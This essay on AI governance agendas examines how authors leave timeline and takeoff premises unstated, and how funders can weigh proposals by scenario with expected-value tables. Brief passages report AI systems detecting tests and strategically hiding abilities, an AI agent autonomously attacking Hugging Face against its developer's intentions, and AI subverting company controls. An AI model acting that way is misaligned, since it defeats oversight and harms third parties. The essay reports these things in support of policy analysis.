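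In IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), executive director Jenny Marron called the year's progress "spiky" and judged that AI agents had delivered mixed results, because AI could automate much of software engineering but still struggled to use a computer. She wanted institutions to be ready for capabilities that advance faster than people's understanding of them. Neither her letter nor the mission statement gives a date for AGI or an estimate of how fast AI would improve afterwards, although IAPS does discuss AGI publicly, as its chief strategy officer did on *The Daily Show* that year.

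Marron's questions for 2026 imply a fairly slow timetable. She asked how federal, state and private bodies should divide oversight, how to govern AI in critical infrastructure, and whether public concern would reshape the debate. Countries usually take years to settle such matters. These would be the wrong questions for someone confident that AI would take over AI research in 2027, unless that person expected decisions made under ordinary politics to shape how governments handle the emergency. IAPS works on both slow institutional questions and sudden crises, which is a sensible hedge for an organisation but means that no single premise about takeoff fits all its work.

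### GovAI's founding premise, ten years later

Unlike IAPS, GovAI looked back at its founding premise. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls the founders' belief that "in the coming decades, progress in AI was likely to transform the world", which he calls speculative for its time. He writes that the transformation has now begun and that the question is what decision-makers can do to shape it.

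Garfinkel's examples are that software engineers hand over more and more of their work to AI, people spend large parts of their days talking to it, and both attackers and defenders use it in cybersecurity. These changes are important, but in its Oxford years the group compared transformative AI to the industrial revolution. Someone who expects AI to be about as important as the smartphone could accept everything he lists, and so could someone who expects superintelligence next year. These observations replace the group's founding premise, which was a forecast the two would have disagreed about.

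Most of GovAI's plans for 2026 depend only on what has already been observed about AI. Its researchers plan to study how AI developers can comply with new laws in California, New York and the European Union, how to audit those developers, and how to track AI's effects on jobs. They have already estimated that, on average, 17% of workers' tasks at American companies are directly exposed to language models, and 47% if companies partly build the models into their other software. Studying that exposure is worthwhile even if AI never improves.

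One new area, the effects of automating AI research, depends much more on future developments, and the plan lists it without a date or a probability. But the plan covers only one year, and GovAI warns that priorities may shift substantially during it. A short planning period gives assumptions less time to prove wrong, though it can't protect them completely, since METR's November report changed several forecasts before the year was over.

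GovAI's training programmes are a bet on longer timelines. GovAI expects to host about 100 seasonal fellows in 2026, each for three months, and about 60% of its alumni have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. A typical fellow from summer 2026 might be starting a first permanent job in summer 2027, and most people need several more years to gain much influence. The programme will be most valuable if governments still depend on human staff in the 2030s, though even newcomers might be useful at once if staff shortages are severe. GovAI says demand for expertise is growing, but a funder has to estimate how long that will last.

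In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, GovAI researchers propose ways to track how far AI has taken over AI research. Companies would record measures such as the share of their research budget spent on capital instead of people, how researchers spend their time, and how often AI systems subvert the company's controls. The introduction cites Sam Altman's expectation of an automated AI researcher by 2028 and the 2025 view of Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that one was a few years away. Both are forecasts by heads of companies, though a careless reader could take 2028 for the paper's own premise. The researchers themselves describe the extent and effects of automation as uncertain.

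The paper does rely on an assumption about speed. If companies report every three months and it takes four reports to see a trend, the measurements will be useful only if automation takes at least a year. If AI went from helping researchers to replacing them in eight months, governments would get only two or three reports during the transition. More frequent reporting would solve this, so the premise depends on the reporting interval, which officials could easily change.

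### Three reasons for leaving out a date

An author who gives no date may have tied the work to a capability instead, may have assumed slow change without noticing, or may not need a timeline at all. To find out which, a reader can imagine that AI reaches the relevant milestone in 2027, then imagine that it happens in 2050, and see what happens to the proposal:

| Why the date is missing | If AI reaches the milestone in 2027 | If AI reaches it in 2050 |
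|---|---|---|
| The author tied the work to a capability threshold | Officials need the results in 2027 | Officials need the same results in 2050 |
| The author assumed slow change | The results come too late | The proposal works as planned |
| The work doesn't need a timeline | The results are useful | The results are useful |

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper by GovAI's Luca Righetti that GovAI summarises in its annual report, gives a good example of a premise tied to a capability threshold. Righetti estimates that if AI raised the share of people with a science or engineering degree who can make a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan attacks, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4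 million deaths in an average epidemic of this kind.

Someone who disagrees about timelines can still use the result. A funder who sees a 20% chance of AI passing the threshold next year can multiply the result by 0.2 to get 2,400 expected deaths that year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the work and arrived at similar medians, though with a lot of uncertainty. The threshold is also easier to check than "transformative AI", because researchers could in principle test how many people with a degree can do the laboratory work with AI's help.

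But thresholds don't entirely remove the need for a timeline. The same annual report describes a study in which GovAI researchers asked experts and forecasters about AI and epidemics. Language models had already passed thresholds the experts had not expected them to reach until after 2030. An agency that had agreed to act at the threshold, but planned its preparations around the experts' dates, would have been unprepared.

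This problem is clear in the Institute for Progress's response to a letter from employees of AI companies. In July 2026, according to IFP, over 1,300 of them called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP's researchers weren't sure that pacing would do more good than harm. They proposed setting thresholds for when automated research is likely to pose severe risks. If AI passed one, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also warned that this would be impossible without preparation now. If the preparation takes two years, the strategy depends on a reasonable chance that AI won't pass the threshold sooner, so it still assumes a minimum timeline.

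A plan to act when AI passes a threshold also depends on someone noticing that it has. IAPS warns that AI systems can detect when people are testing them and change their answers strategically. If a model hid its abilities, the plan could fail even though everyone had followed it.

An assumption of slow change is harder to spot, because ordinary policymaking depends on it. Officials collect evidence, consult, draft a rule and give companies time to comply, and hardly anyone explains why conditions won't change too much in the meantime. *Preparing for AI Agent Governance* is a useful test. This agenda from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, lists 12 main questions and 45 detailed ones about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. It recommends gathering evidence before making prescriptive rules, partly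 through sandboxes, where companies try out new systems under a regulator's supervision.

Partnership on AI does state part of its premise, which is that reliability and security problems have held back adoption, "giving policymakers an opportunity to prepare thoughtfully". The introduction doesn't say how long this opportunity will last. If the research takes two years, a sandbox one year and rule-making another two, the first rules will take effect after five years. The agenda therefore depends on agents staying fairly harmless for about that long, or on officials being able to act sooner in an emergency.

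Slow adoption supports that assumption for only some harms. If few companies use agents, agents can't replace many workers. But agents can do damage before anyone adopts them. IAPS describes the attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as the first known case of AI autonomously choosing a target and carrying out an attack from start to finish against its developer's intentions. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing them, so slow adoption by customers did not protect Hugging Face.

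An author can defend the slow premise with good arguments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign policy think tank, describes a "patient" group who think that limits in current technology will hold AI back, and that unreliable answers and the difficulty of reorganising companies will slow adoption. Adding a sentence or two of that argument to an agenda on agents would show readers that slow change is a claim and let them check whether the evidence still supports it.

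The third case is work that would be worthwhile on any timeline. When Fist, Khan and colleagues worked out IFP's proposals in detail in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they required each measure to cost little or bring clear benefits "even if automated AI R&D and its attendant risks prove unlikely". The reader still has to check the costs and benefits, but that is usually much easier than settling when AI will automate research.

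Researchers can also test whether a policy needs a particular premise. RAND's *Managing AI's Economic Future* tested policies across many possible futures instead of picking the best policy for a single forecast. It measured how often each policy achieved its aim and how much worse it did than the best available choice. Whatever the aim, all the best packages included strong rewards for vertical automation, meaning improvements to machines at tasks they already do. But a policy that succeeds in every simulation might still fail if AI becomes able to do all human work and the model didn't include that possibility.

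### Where the procedure fails

Opposed premises can lead to the same recommendation, as Narayanan and Kapoor found with the *AI 2027* team. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes how experts disagree about the automation of AI research and argues for more transparency about it. At present, nearly everything the public knows about this automation comes from information that companies choose to release. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion wants more information as a warning, and someone who expects progress to stall wants it to calm people down, so a reader can't tell from the recommendation which premise the writer holds.

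The details of a recommendation sometimes reveal its unstated premises. A person who fears that AI could go from assisting researchers to replacing them in eight months should want monthly reports, while someone who expects a decade of gradual change would probably settle for annual ones. It also helps to ask what else the author could have recommended for the same money. A government that pays for surge capacity instead of permanent staff shows that it takes sudden crises seriously. But an author may recommend annual reports only because companies already publish other reports every year, and then readers can't infer the author's assumptions about AI from that choice.

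The procedure also can't show what an author believes. An IAPS researcher who expects AGI in 2028 and one who expects it in 2045 could write the same paper on checking chip exports, and both could leave out the date because they thought it would distract or annoy officials. A funder can judge whether the paper is worth paying for without knowing the author's timeline, but a funder choosing whom to trust with the next decision needs to know it and can find out only by asking the author.

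How well a reader answers the last question, about what would make the proposal pointless, depends on their imagination. Someone who applied it to Partnership on AI's agenda in 2025 might have thought of agents that commit fraud or put people out of work, but missed the possibility that agents in a company's own test would break into another company. Two readers with opposite views of AI will probably find more such scenarios than one, especially if each makes a list before seeing the other's.

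## How a reader who rejects the scenario can still value the work

If a funder works out that the emergency plan depends on AI taking over AI research before 2029, and thinks this is unlikely, that alone is not a reason to turn the plan down. The plan might be so useful in that scenario that even a small chance of it justifies the cost, and it might also do some good in other scenarios.

Expected value combines these considerations. The funder divides the future into scenarios that don't overlap and that together cover every possibility. Each scenario s has a probability, P(s). The work also has a conditional value in each scenario, V(s), which is how much it would be worth if that scenario came true. Then:

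expected value = the sum, over all scenarios, of P(s) × V(s)

A proposal's expected value depends on how likely each scenario is and how valuable the work would be in it. An author who has spent months on a proposal probably knows better than the funder what it would achieve in each scenario, but has no such advantage in predicting when AI will arrive. If the author publishes the work's value in each scenario separately from the probabilities, the funder can accept those values and use different probabilities.

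### Two funders and two proposals

The table gives invented conditional values, on a common scale, for the emergency plan and the regulator's hundred engineers at the same cost. The milestone is again AI that can do all the work of AI research.

| When AI reaches the milestone | Emergency plan | Regulator's engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 10 | 0 |
| 2029 to 2036 | 3 | 5 |
| After 2036, or never | 0.5 | 6 |

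Officials could use the plan almost as written before 2029. In the early 2030s they would have to replace the names and update the legal powers, and after that only the general procedure would be useful. The regulator would have too few trained engineers to make much difference before 2029, but it would have a complete and experienced team afterwards.

Two funders who accept every number in that table can still disagree about what to fund:

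| Funder | Probability of each period | Emergency plan | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects early arrival | 50%, 30%, 20% | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Expects late arrival | 10%, 30%, 60% | 2.2 | 5.1 |

The plan's 6.0, for example, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.2 × 0.5. The two funders should pick different proposals, and neither needs to think the other has misjudged the work.

A funder who is unsure of the probabilities can find the point at which the ranking flips. Let p be the chance of arrival before 2029, and suppose the two later periods are equally likely. The plan is then worth 10p + 1.75 × (1 − p), and the engineers are worth 5.5 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is about 27%. The plan ranks higher at both 40% and 60%, so the funder doesn't have to decide between those estimates. The invented distribution used earlier is close to the threshold. It gives 25%, 45% and 30% to the three periods,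 if the probability for 2033 to 2040 is spread evenly, and the totals are 4.0 for the plan and 4.05 for the engineers. A funder with that distribution has more reason to study timelines further before choosing than one who puts the chance of arrival before 2029 at 40% or 60%.

Now suppose the emergency plan's author publishes only the total of 6.0 and the probabilities behind it. The funder who expects late arrival can't work out their own total from this, because many sets of conditional values produce 6.0. A plan worth 12 before 2029 and nothing afterwards would give the author a total of 6.0, but this funder should value it at 1.2. A plan worth 0, 10 and 15 in the three periods would also give the author 6.0, but this funder should value it at 12.

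A funder can also use the separate values to see which of the author's claims to examine. The late-arrival funder puts 60% on the period after 2036, so the engineers' value of 6 in that period matters most. The plan would come out ahead only if that value fell to about 1.2. The early-arrival funder prefers the plan because of its value of 10 before 2029, and would change their mind only if that value fell below 3.4.

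Someone certain that AI won't reach the milestone before 2029 should still give the plan some value. If they consider the two later periods equally likely, the plan is worth 1.75 to them, compared with 5.5 for the engineers.

Many agendas describe only one scenario. If a funder gives early arrival a 10% chance and sees only the plan's value in that scenario, which is 10, the funder would know that the plan is worth at least 1.0, provided it does no harm in the other scenarios. But some plans could do harm in other scenarios, as MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposal to speed up algorithmic progress would in a world without a software feedback loop.

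### Levin's weighting of decisions by date

Trevor Levin's *Timelines to what?* (tlevin, June 2026) applies a similar calculation to career choices. He argues that people should ask when the most important decisions about AI will be made, instead of when AI will reach some level of capability. Some of those decisions will come shortly before or after AI becomes able to threaten human survival. Others, such as how to use AI to improve civilisation, could come much later.

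Levin's example is a person deciding whether to take a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree makes the person 40% more effective per year until the end of 2036 and makes no difference after that. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the options tie, because the person can work for seven years without the degree or five years with it, and 5 × 1.4 = 7. When Levin uses a spread of arrival dates instead of a single date, the degree barely wins.

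Levin then replaces the arrival dates with the dates of important decisions. He bases his timelines on those of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, which he gives as roughly a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028 and 50% by March 2031. But Greenblatt expects important decisions to come noticeably later. In conversation with Levin, he endorsed something like 15% of their importance falling before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036, and 40% later. With these weights, taking the degree comes out more clearly ahead. If the person's impact in each period counts in proportion to the period's weight, taking the degree scores 0.63 up to the end of 2036 and starting work at once scores 0.60.

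Finally, Levin adjusts for leverage, meaning how much difference the same effort makes in one period compared with another. He gives two reasons, both from Greenblatt, to expect more leverage if the important decisions come soon. Fewer people will be working on the problem, and those who are can aim more precisely because they probably know which companies, techniques and politicians will matter. He multiplies the weight before 2029 by 3 and the weight after 2036 by one third, leaves the other two unchanged, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The last four rows of this table repeat his calculation with invented weights:

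| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of decisions, as Greenblatt saw it | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Levin's multiplier | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Result | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| A sceptic's view of importance | 5% | 15% | 20% | 60% |
| Result with the same multipliers | 21% | 21% | 29% | 29% |
| The view of someone who expects decisions sooner | 30% | 21% | 16% | 33% |
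| Result with the same multipliers | 65% | 15% | 12% | 8% |

With Levin's own weights, the degree now loses by about 0.60 to 0.87. He compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a less powerful hose.

The multipliers are the weakest part of this. Levin says they come from "crudely repurposing" the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, the charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. He acknowledges they may be totally wrong, and thinks the arguments for more extreme multipliers are about as good as those for milder ones.

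This hardly matters for the decision about the degree, though. Starting work at once is better than doing the degree whenever the multiplier for the years before 2029 is above 1.2, so the true multiplier could be less than half of Levin's figure without changing his advice. It matters much more to a funder dividing a budget between periods, because without any multipliers the share for the period after 2036 would be 40% instead of 13%.

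The sceptic's row shows why publishing each step was useful. Someone who thinks only 5% of the important decisions will come before 2029 can still accept his argument about leverage, and would then put about a fifth of their effort into that period. Someone who accepts the dates but rejects the multipliers can go back to the first row.

Levin adds in a footnote that a master's degree is a fairly flexible choice, since it is reasonably useful if nothing decisive happens before 2029. He thinks research aimed at longer timelines does worse, because researchers have to guess at a situation that may be quite different from the present.

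### Whether medium timelines are worth more

Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill looked at leverage more closely in Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (January 2026). Leaving probabilities aside, they compared how much good the same resources could do in three scenarios, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

They divide this good into two kinds. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover is worth the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. Improving the future that follows if there is no takeover is worth the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. If work of the second kind would improve that future by 10%, it is worth 8% to someone who thinks people have an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover, but 1% to someone who puts the chance at 10%.

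Arguments for focusing on short timelines usually concentrate on how much risk people could remove. Taylor and MacAskill add that the future may also be worth more in some scenarios than in others. Each of them estimated this by multiplying the chances that four things go right, each on condition that there is no takeover and that the things listed above it have also gone right:

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
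|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No group of fewer than 20 people controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a war or pandemic, does lasting damage | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| People reflect well on their values and make good bargains with those who disagree | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
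| Value of the future, as they report it | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

MacAskill's estimates of the future's value are far lower than Taylor's, mainly because he sets a much higher bar for good enough values. But only the ratio matters when choosing between scenarios, and their ratios are closer. Taylor estimates that the future is 29% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, and MacAskill estimates 54%, which they summarise as 30 to 50%.

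Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point if AI research is automated in 2035. To do as much good in the 2027 scenario, they would have to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. That range accounts for leverage but not for how likely each scenario is. For a funder who thinks automation around 2035 is twice as likely as automation by the end of 2027, the figures double to about 2.6 and 3.1 points.

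Taylor and MacAskill think that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet the lower bar, and should focus on short timelines. They suggest that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035, because a donor can't usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in a year if there is no time to train anybody. Over ten years, a donor could spend that money gradually, and might eventually hire AI systems to do the research. For work on improving the future, they tentatively recommend longer timelines, such as 2045, because people are more likely to have avoided a takeover in those. An agenda can thus deserve different amounts of attention from its author and its funder, even if they agree on every probability.

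Publishing the separate estimates lets readers find a mistake they couldn't have found from the ranking alone. Taylor's four percentages for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not 0.14, so her future is worth about 75% more in 2035 than in 2045, instead of the 93% in the note. The correction doesn't change the ranking.

Readers can also replace a premise they reject, if the paper explains how it affects the estimate. Taylor believes that China is more likely to gain a decisive lead over every other country on longer timelines, and puts the chance at 10%, 30% and 50% in her three scenarios. She thinks a Chinese lead would have about a 50% chance of ending in extreme concentration of power, compared with 22%, 10% and 7% for an American lead in the same scenarios. A reader who thinks a Chinese lead would be no more dangerous than an American one can use the American figures for both. If her other estimates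 stay the same, the future is then worth about 44% more in 2035 than in 2027, instead of about 30%.

A reader can overwrite the numbers in the rows on values and reflection, but can't trace how much of each comes from a particular belief about China or the speed of takeoff. Taylor calls her numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill writes that he is particularly unsure of his figures for reflection. They both write that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on a different day, could easily have made short timelines look best, and that their main point is to take the value of the future into account at all. A funder should treat the 30 to 50% as a reason to look for large advantages before favouring short timelines, not as a measurement.

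### Whether work for early arrival is useful later

Taylor and MacAskill compare the same resources in different scenarios, but a researcher who prepares for the wrong scenario may still produce something useful. In a reply to Ord's essay on broad timelines, Greenblatt argued that work focused on short timelines transfers fairly well to longer ones and generally does little harm there. He thinks work focused on long timelines tends to transfer less well to short ones in practice. If he is right, most people should focus on short timelines even if they are quite unsure about the dates, because their work would lose less of its value if they were wrong.

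In the formula, this claim concerns the conditional values. Work aimed at early arrival would keep much of its value in the later rows, while work aimed at late arrival would be worth little in the first row. The invented proposals partly fit this pattern. The engineers are worth nothing if AI reaches the milestone before 2029, and the plan keeps 30% of its value if AI reaches it between 2029 and 2036, but only 5% if AI reaches it later.

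Transfer could well be better than this. Taylor and MacAskill point out that direct work aimed at short timelines builds a research community that could turn to other problems if AI takes longer. Suppose the officials who wrote the emergency plan stayed in government and became its experts on AI, so that the plan was worth 3 after 2036 instead of 0.5. The funder who expects late arrival would then value it at 3.7, still well below the engineers' 5.1. To change that funder's choice, the plan would have to be worth about 5.3 after 2036, nearly as much as the engineers. Good transfer can therefore settle a close decision, but it does little to change the choice of someone who is confident that AI will take a long time.

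Greenblatt gave no examples or data for the claim, and it probably holds for only some work. A method for detecting deception in current AI models might remain useful for decades, or become worthless as soon as developers change how they build models. Ord's essay suggests one way short-timeline work could do harm later. If AI takes much longer than people warned, the public may consider the warnings discredited, and the people who gave them may lose influence. This risk applies to public campaigns built around an early date, but hardly to technical research. Taylor and MacAskill also note that people can't always postpone work aimed at long timelines without losing something.

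The counterargument Greenblatt found most persuasive is that the case for focusing on short timelines weakens if a large share of the work should go into improving the future instead of preventing a takeover, and if such work has more leverage on long timelines. He didn't accept either condition at the time, but said he was very uncertain. Taylor and MacAskill had already tentatively supported the second condition in their January note. In the 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, but argued that broad timelines call for a balanced portfolio.

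An author can make it much easier to judge which work would stay useful under a different timeline by assessing each part of a proposal separately. In the emergency plan, the list of contacts in other governments would need regular updating but keep its purpose, and the rule about who takes charge would last until the next reorganisation. The section on what to ask a particular company might be useless within two years. A funder who expects AI to arrive late could pay for the parts that last.

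### Where the calculation can mislead

Sorting scenarios only by date leaves out takeoff. Even after an early milestone, the engineers would be ready in time if takeoff were slow enough. So each value in the first row is really an average over takeoff speeds, and a funder who disagrees about takeoff can't correct it without seeing the parts. Here is the first row split in two, again with invented values:

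| AI reaches the milestone before 2029 | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plan | 13 | 3 |
| Regulator's engineers | 0 | 5 |

If 70% of early arrivals led to a fast takeoff, the plan would still be worth 10 in the first period, and the engineers would be worth 1.5 instead of 0. The funder who gave the three periods 50%, 30% and 20% would still prefer the plan, by 6.0 to about 3.5. If the same funder thought that only 20% of early arrivals would lead to a fast takeoff, the plan would be worth 5 in the first period and the engineers 4. The totals would then be 3.5 for the plan and 4.7 for the engineers, so the funder would prefer the engineers even though the timeline had not changed.

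Multiplying the chance of early arrival by the chance of a fast takeoff gives the wrong probability of getting both if the two are linked, and Forethought gives reasons to think they are. AI could speed up its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding the factories that make them. Improving software is the quickest of these and probably the easiest to automate, so an early takeoff is more likely to be a fast one. Also, if each improvement in AI were difficult and expensive, AI would arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards.

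Treating timelines and takeoff speed as independent can cause a large error. Suppose the chance of arrival before 2029 is 50%, and takeoff is fast in 70% of early cases and 10% of late ones. The overall chance of a fast takeoff is then 40%. Multiplying 50% by 40% gives a 20% chance of an early arrival with a fast takeoff, but the correct figure is 50% × 70%, or 35%. A reader who used the 20% figure would value an agenda for that scenario at little more than half its worth. An author can prevent this error by giving the chance of a fast takeoff separately for early and late arrival.

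People also disagree about the conditional values. If Frelinger and Mueller filled in the table for a proposal to make the AI industry more resilient, they would presumably give it a much higher value than Barnett and Scher would in a scenario where a rival suddenly takes the lead. Publishing conditional values shows the funder that the two sides disagree about what defences can do, not about dates, though it doesn't resolve the dispute. The funder could then usefully ask each side for its reasons, which a better forecast of AI progress wouldn't supply.

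Neglectedness raises a different difficulty because it depends on what everybody else believes. Suppose Levin's multiplier of 3 came entirely from how few people are preparing for early arrival, and the value of each extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent. If funders read his argument and tripled their spending on the period before 2029, the multiplier would fall to 1. His 44% would then be roughly the share the whole field should reach, and no longer a reason for the next donor to favour that period. Levin says he isn't sure the field's actual allocation is far from the one his numbers imply. If it is close, much of the adjustment may have happened already.

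Beliefs about arrival dates can change quickly. After METR's November report, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved towards earlier dates. If donors follow them, work on early arrival will become less neglected just as it becomes more likely to matter. The work can still be precisely targeted for as long as the same companies and politicians stay in charge, so an agenda should state neglectedness and precise targeting as separate advantages.

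Finally, a funder can easily count leverage twice. The emergency plan's value of 10 already accounts for how few other people are preparing such plans and for the author's knowledge of which companies to prepare for. Suppose the funder with probabilities of 25%, 45% and 30% also applied Levin's multipliers of 3, 1 and one third. The weights would become 58%, 35% and 8%, and the tie between the two proposals would become a lead of about 6.8 to 2.2 for the plan, even though the funder had learned nothing new. Anyone who publishes a conditional value needs to say whether it already accounts for how much other people are doing.

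### What funders ask applicants to state

A funder could collect this information simply by asking for it. Published calls for proposals mostly don't, although several funders state premises of their own:

| Call | The funder's premise | What applicants have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI governance | AI could cause catastrophic harm "soon (e.g. in the next 15 years)" | A plausible strategy for reducing the risk, a track record, good judgment, awareness of what could go wrong, a reasonable budget |
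| Coefficient Giving, building capacity | Transformative AI may come in "the coming decades" | Who they are, what the project is and what they would do |
| Coefficient Giving, global health | Several very different futures are possible | A clear path from the work to better health or incomes |
| Foresight Institute, AI safety | AGI timelines are short | Progress that fits those timelines, with results in one to three years |

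Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance closed on 25 January 2026, and the funder expects to open similar ones. It assessed short expressions of interest mainly on strategy, track record and judgment. Its criteria don't mention timelines, but they include "reasoning transparency", the quality that Muehlhauser's guide describes, and the ability to identify the main ways in which a project could fail. The emergency plan could obviously fail if AI arrived ten years later than it assumes, so a careful applicant could state the timeline when describing how the project might fail. The funder also invited research on timelines and takeoff speeds themselves, and expected many strong applicants to hold views that differ significantly from those of most of its staff. It is hard to allow for these differences unless applicants describe them.

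The other programmes require less. Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* pays for training, events and groups. These take years to produce experienced people, so their value depends heavily on how soon transformative AI arrives. The funder's *Career development and transition funding* supports people through graduate study, the choice in Levin's example. Applicants submit a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, a budget, a CV and answers to a few other questions. They have to explain how the activity would lead to a career that reduces global risks, and the funder accepts that their plans may be unlikely to work out. The published requirements don't include a question about what would happen to those plans if transformative AI arrived before graduation, though the application forms may.

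Deena Mousa's call for work on global health, *Coefficient Giving RFP* (2026), comes closest to an approach based on several scenarios. Mousa described futures in which AI compresses decades of medical progress into a few years, speeds up laboratory discovery but not clinical trials, produces explosive economic growth, or removes the service jobs that poorer countries rely on to develop. She didn't expect applicants to settle which would happen, but she did want proposals to show how the work would lead to real benefits, for example by informing a particular decision. That path could look very different in each future. A network for clinical trials would be very valuable if AI produced a flood of new drugs, and much less so if it mainly removed jobs. Applicants could say which futures their path depends on without giving any probabilities.

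The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds research on emerging technologies, sets a timeline assumption for its applicants and states it clearly. Its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, open until 31 October 2026, lists "Feasibility within short AGI timelines" among its criteria and gives priority to projects that can show concrete results in the next one to three years. The regulator's engineers, who need six years, would therefore probably score badly, however valuable they might be in the 2030s. An applicant who expects AGI in 2045 could still win a grant for a quick project without having to tell Foresight about the disagreement.

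Coefficient Giving also has a Short Timelines Special Projects team, led by Claire Zabel, which looks for initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. With this team and a capacity programme that looks decades ahead, the funder is dividing its work by scenario, much as Ord's balanced portfolio would suggest. A proposal that states its value under each scenario would help staff decide where it belongs.

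Asking applicants for a single expected value would be worse than asking for nothing, because each would use their own probabilities. Suppose the emergency plan's author expects early arrival and reports 6.0, while the staffing proposal's author expects late arrival and reports 5.1. A funder who compares the two numbers will choose the plan. But if the funder gives the three periods 20%, 40% and 40%, the plan is worth 3.4 and the staffing proposal 4.4. The plan came out ahead in the first comparison because its author expects a shorter timeline. A funder could avoid this by asking every applicant for the three conditional values and applying one set of probabilities to all of them.

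## What stating premises costs, and whether it helps

Authors often have good reasons for leaving their timelines out of an agenda. Stating them may divide a coalition whose members joined for different reasons, and a forecast that names a year may turn out to be wrong. Officials may stop reading at the word "superintelligence", and a forecast of early arrival may persuade a government to race. If funders require everyone to state their timelines, they may get the same uninformative statement from each author.

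### Agreement without shared reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on what to do but not on why. For example, two judges with opposite theories of punishment can agree that a particular sentence is too long. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to AI policy, where researchers worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, seemed at odds with researchers worried about far more capable AI. They proposed that the two groups set their dispute aside when it looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent.

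They thought this could work for norms on publishing research that others might misuse, limits on military AI, action against disinformation, and protection from systems that let authorities shape what citizens see and do. For example, people worried about the next election and people worried about the next century both want the public to be able to recognise lies, so lawmakers can act on disinformation without siding with either group.

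Stix and Maas also argue that a divided field loses influence, because policymakers start to treat quarrelling experts as interest groups. They cite nanotechnology as a warning, where a public dispute between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley in 2003 cemented a caricature of the field. One of their success stories is the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems and prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting them. But by Stix and Maas's own account, those scientists shared a theory as well as a policy and spread a new understanding of how nuclear deterrence works, so the example supports giving reasons at least as much as withholding them.

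Stix and Maas admit that such agreements can be brittle, because nobody has examined where the partners' reasons differ. Suppose two groups back a law that makes AI companies report their largest training runs. One expects AI to take over AI research by 2030 and wants warning before that happens. The other wants to know how much electricity data centres use. If the companies offer to publish yearly electricity figures instead, the second group will accept and the coalition will split during the negotiation. Each group could have warned the other by stating in one sentence what it needed from the law.

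They add that a quick deal on one policy can cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. They also note that partners may agree only on a vague principle, such as responsible development, that commits nobody to anything.

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which researchers use to sort themselves, mix up four separate matters: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. A researcher who asks whether today's data collection will permanently change people's expectations of privacy is studying the distant effects of current AI, so neither label fits. Prunkl and Whittlestone worry that such questions get neglected as a result.

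Prunkl and Whittlestone's best example concerns a timeline that nobody had stated. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed superhuman AI was near. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem at the time. They advise researchers to state the beliefs behind their priorities. They praise the preface of Dafoe's 2018 agenda for saying that the agenda concentrates on extreme risks, though they wanted more of his reasoning.

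The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because their advice suits different kinds of document. Signatories to a joint letter can ask for one action without giving their reasons, but readers of an agenda can't check how it ranks questions unless they know the reasons for the ranking. Stating premises also need not break an agreement, as the joint article by the *AI 2027* team, Narayanan and Kapoor showed, though a few writers can do this more easily than a coalition of forty organisations that need to keep their donors.

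### When a named year passes

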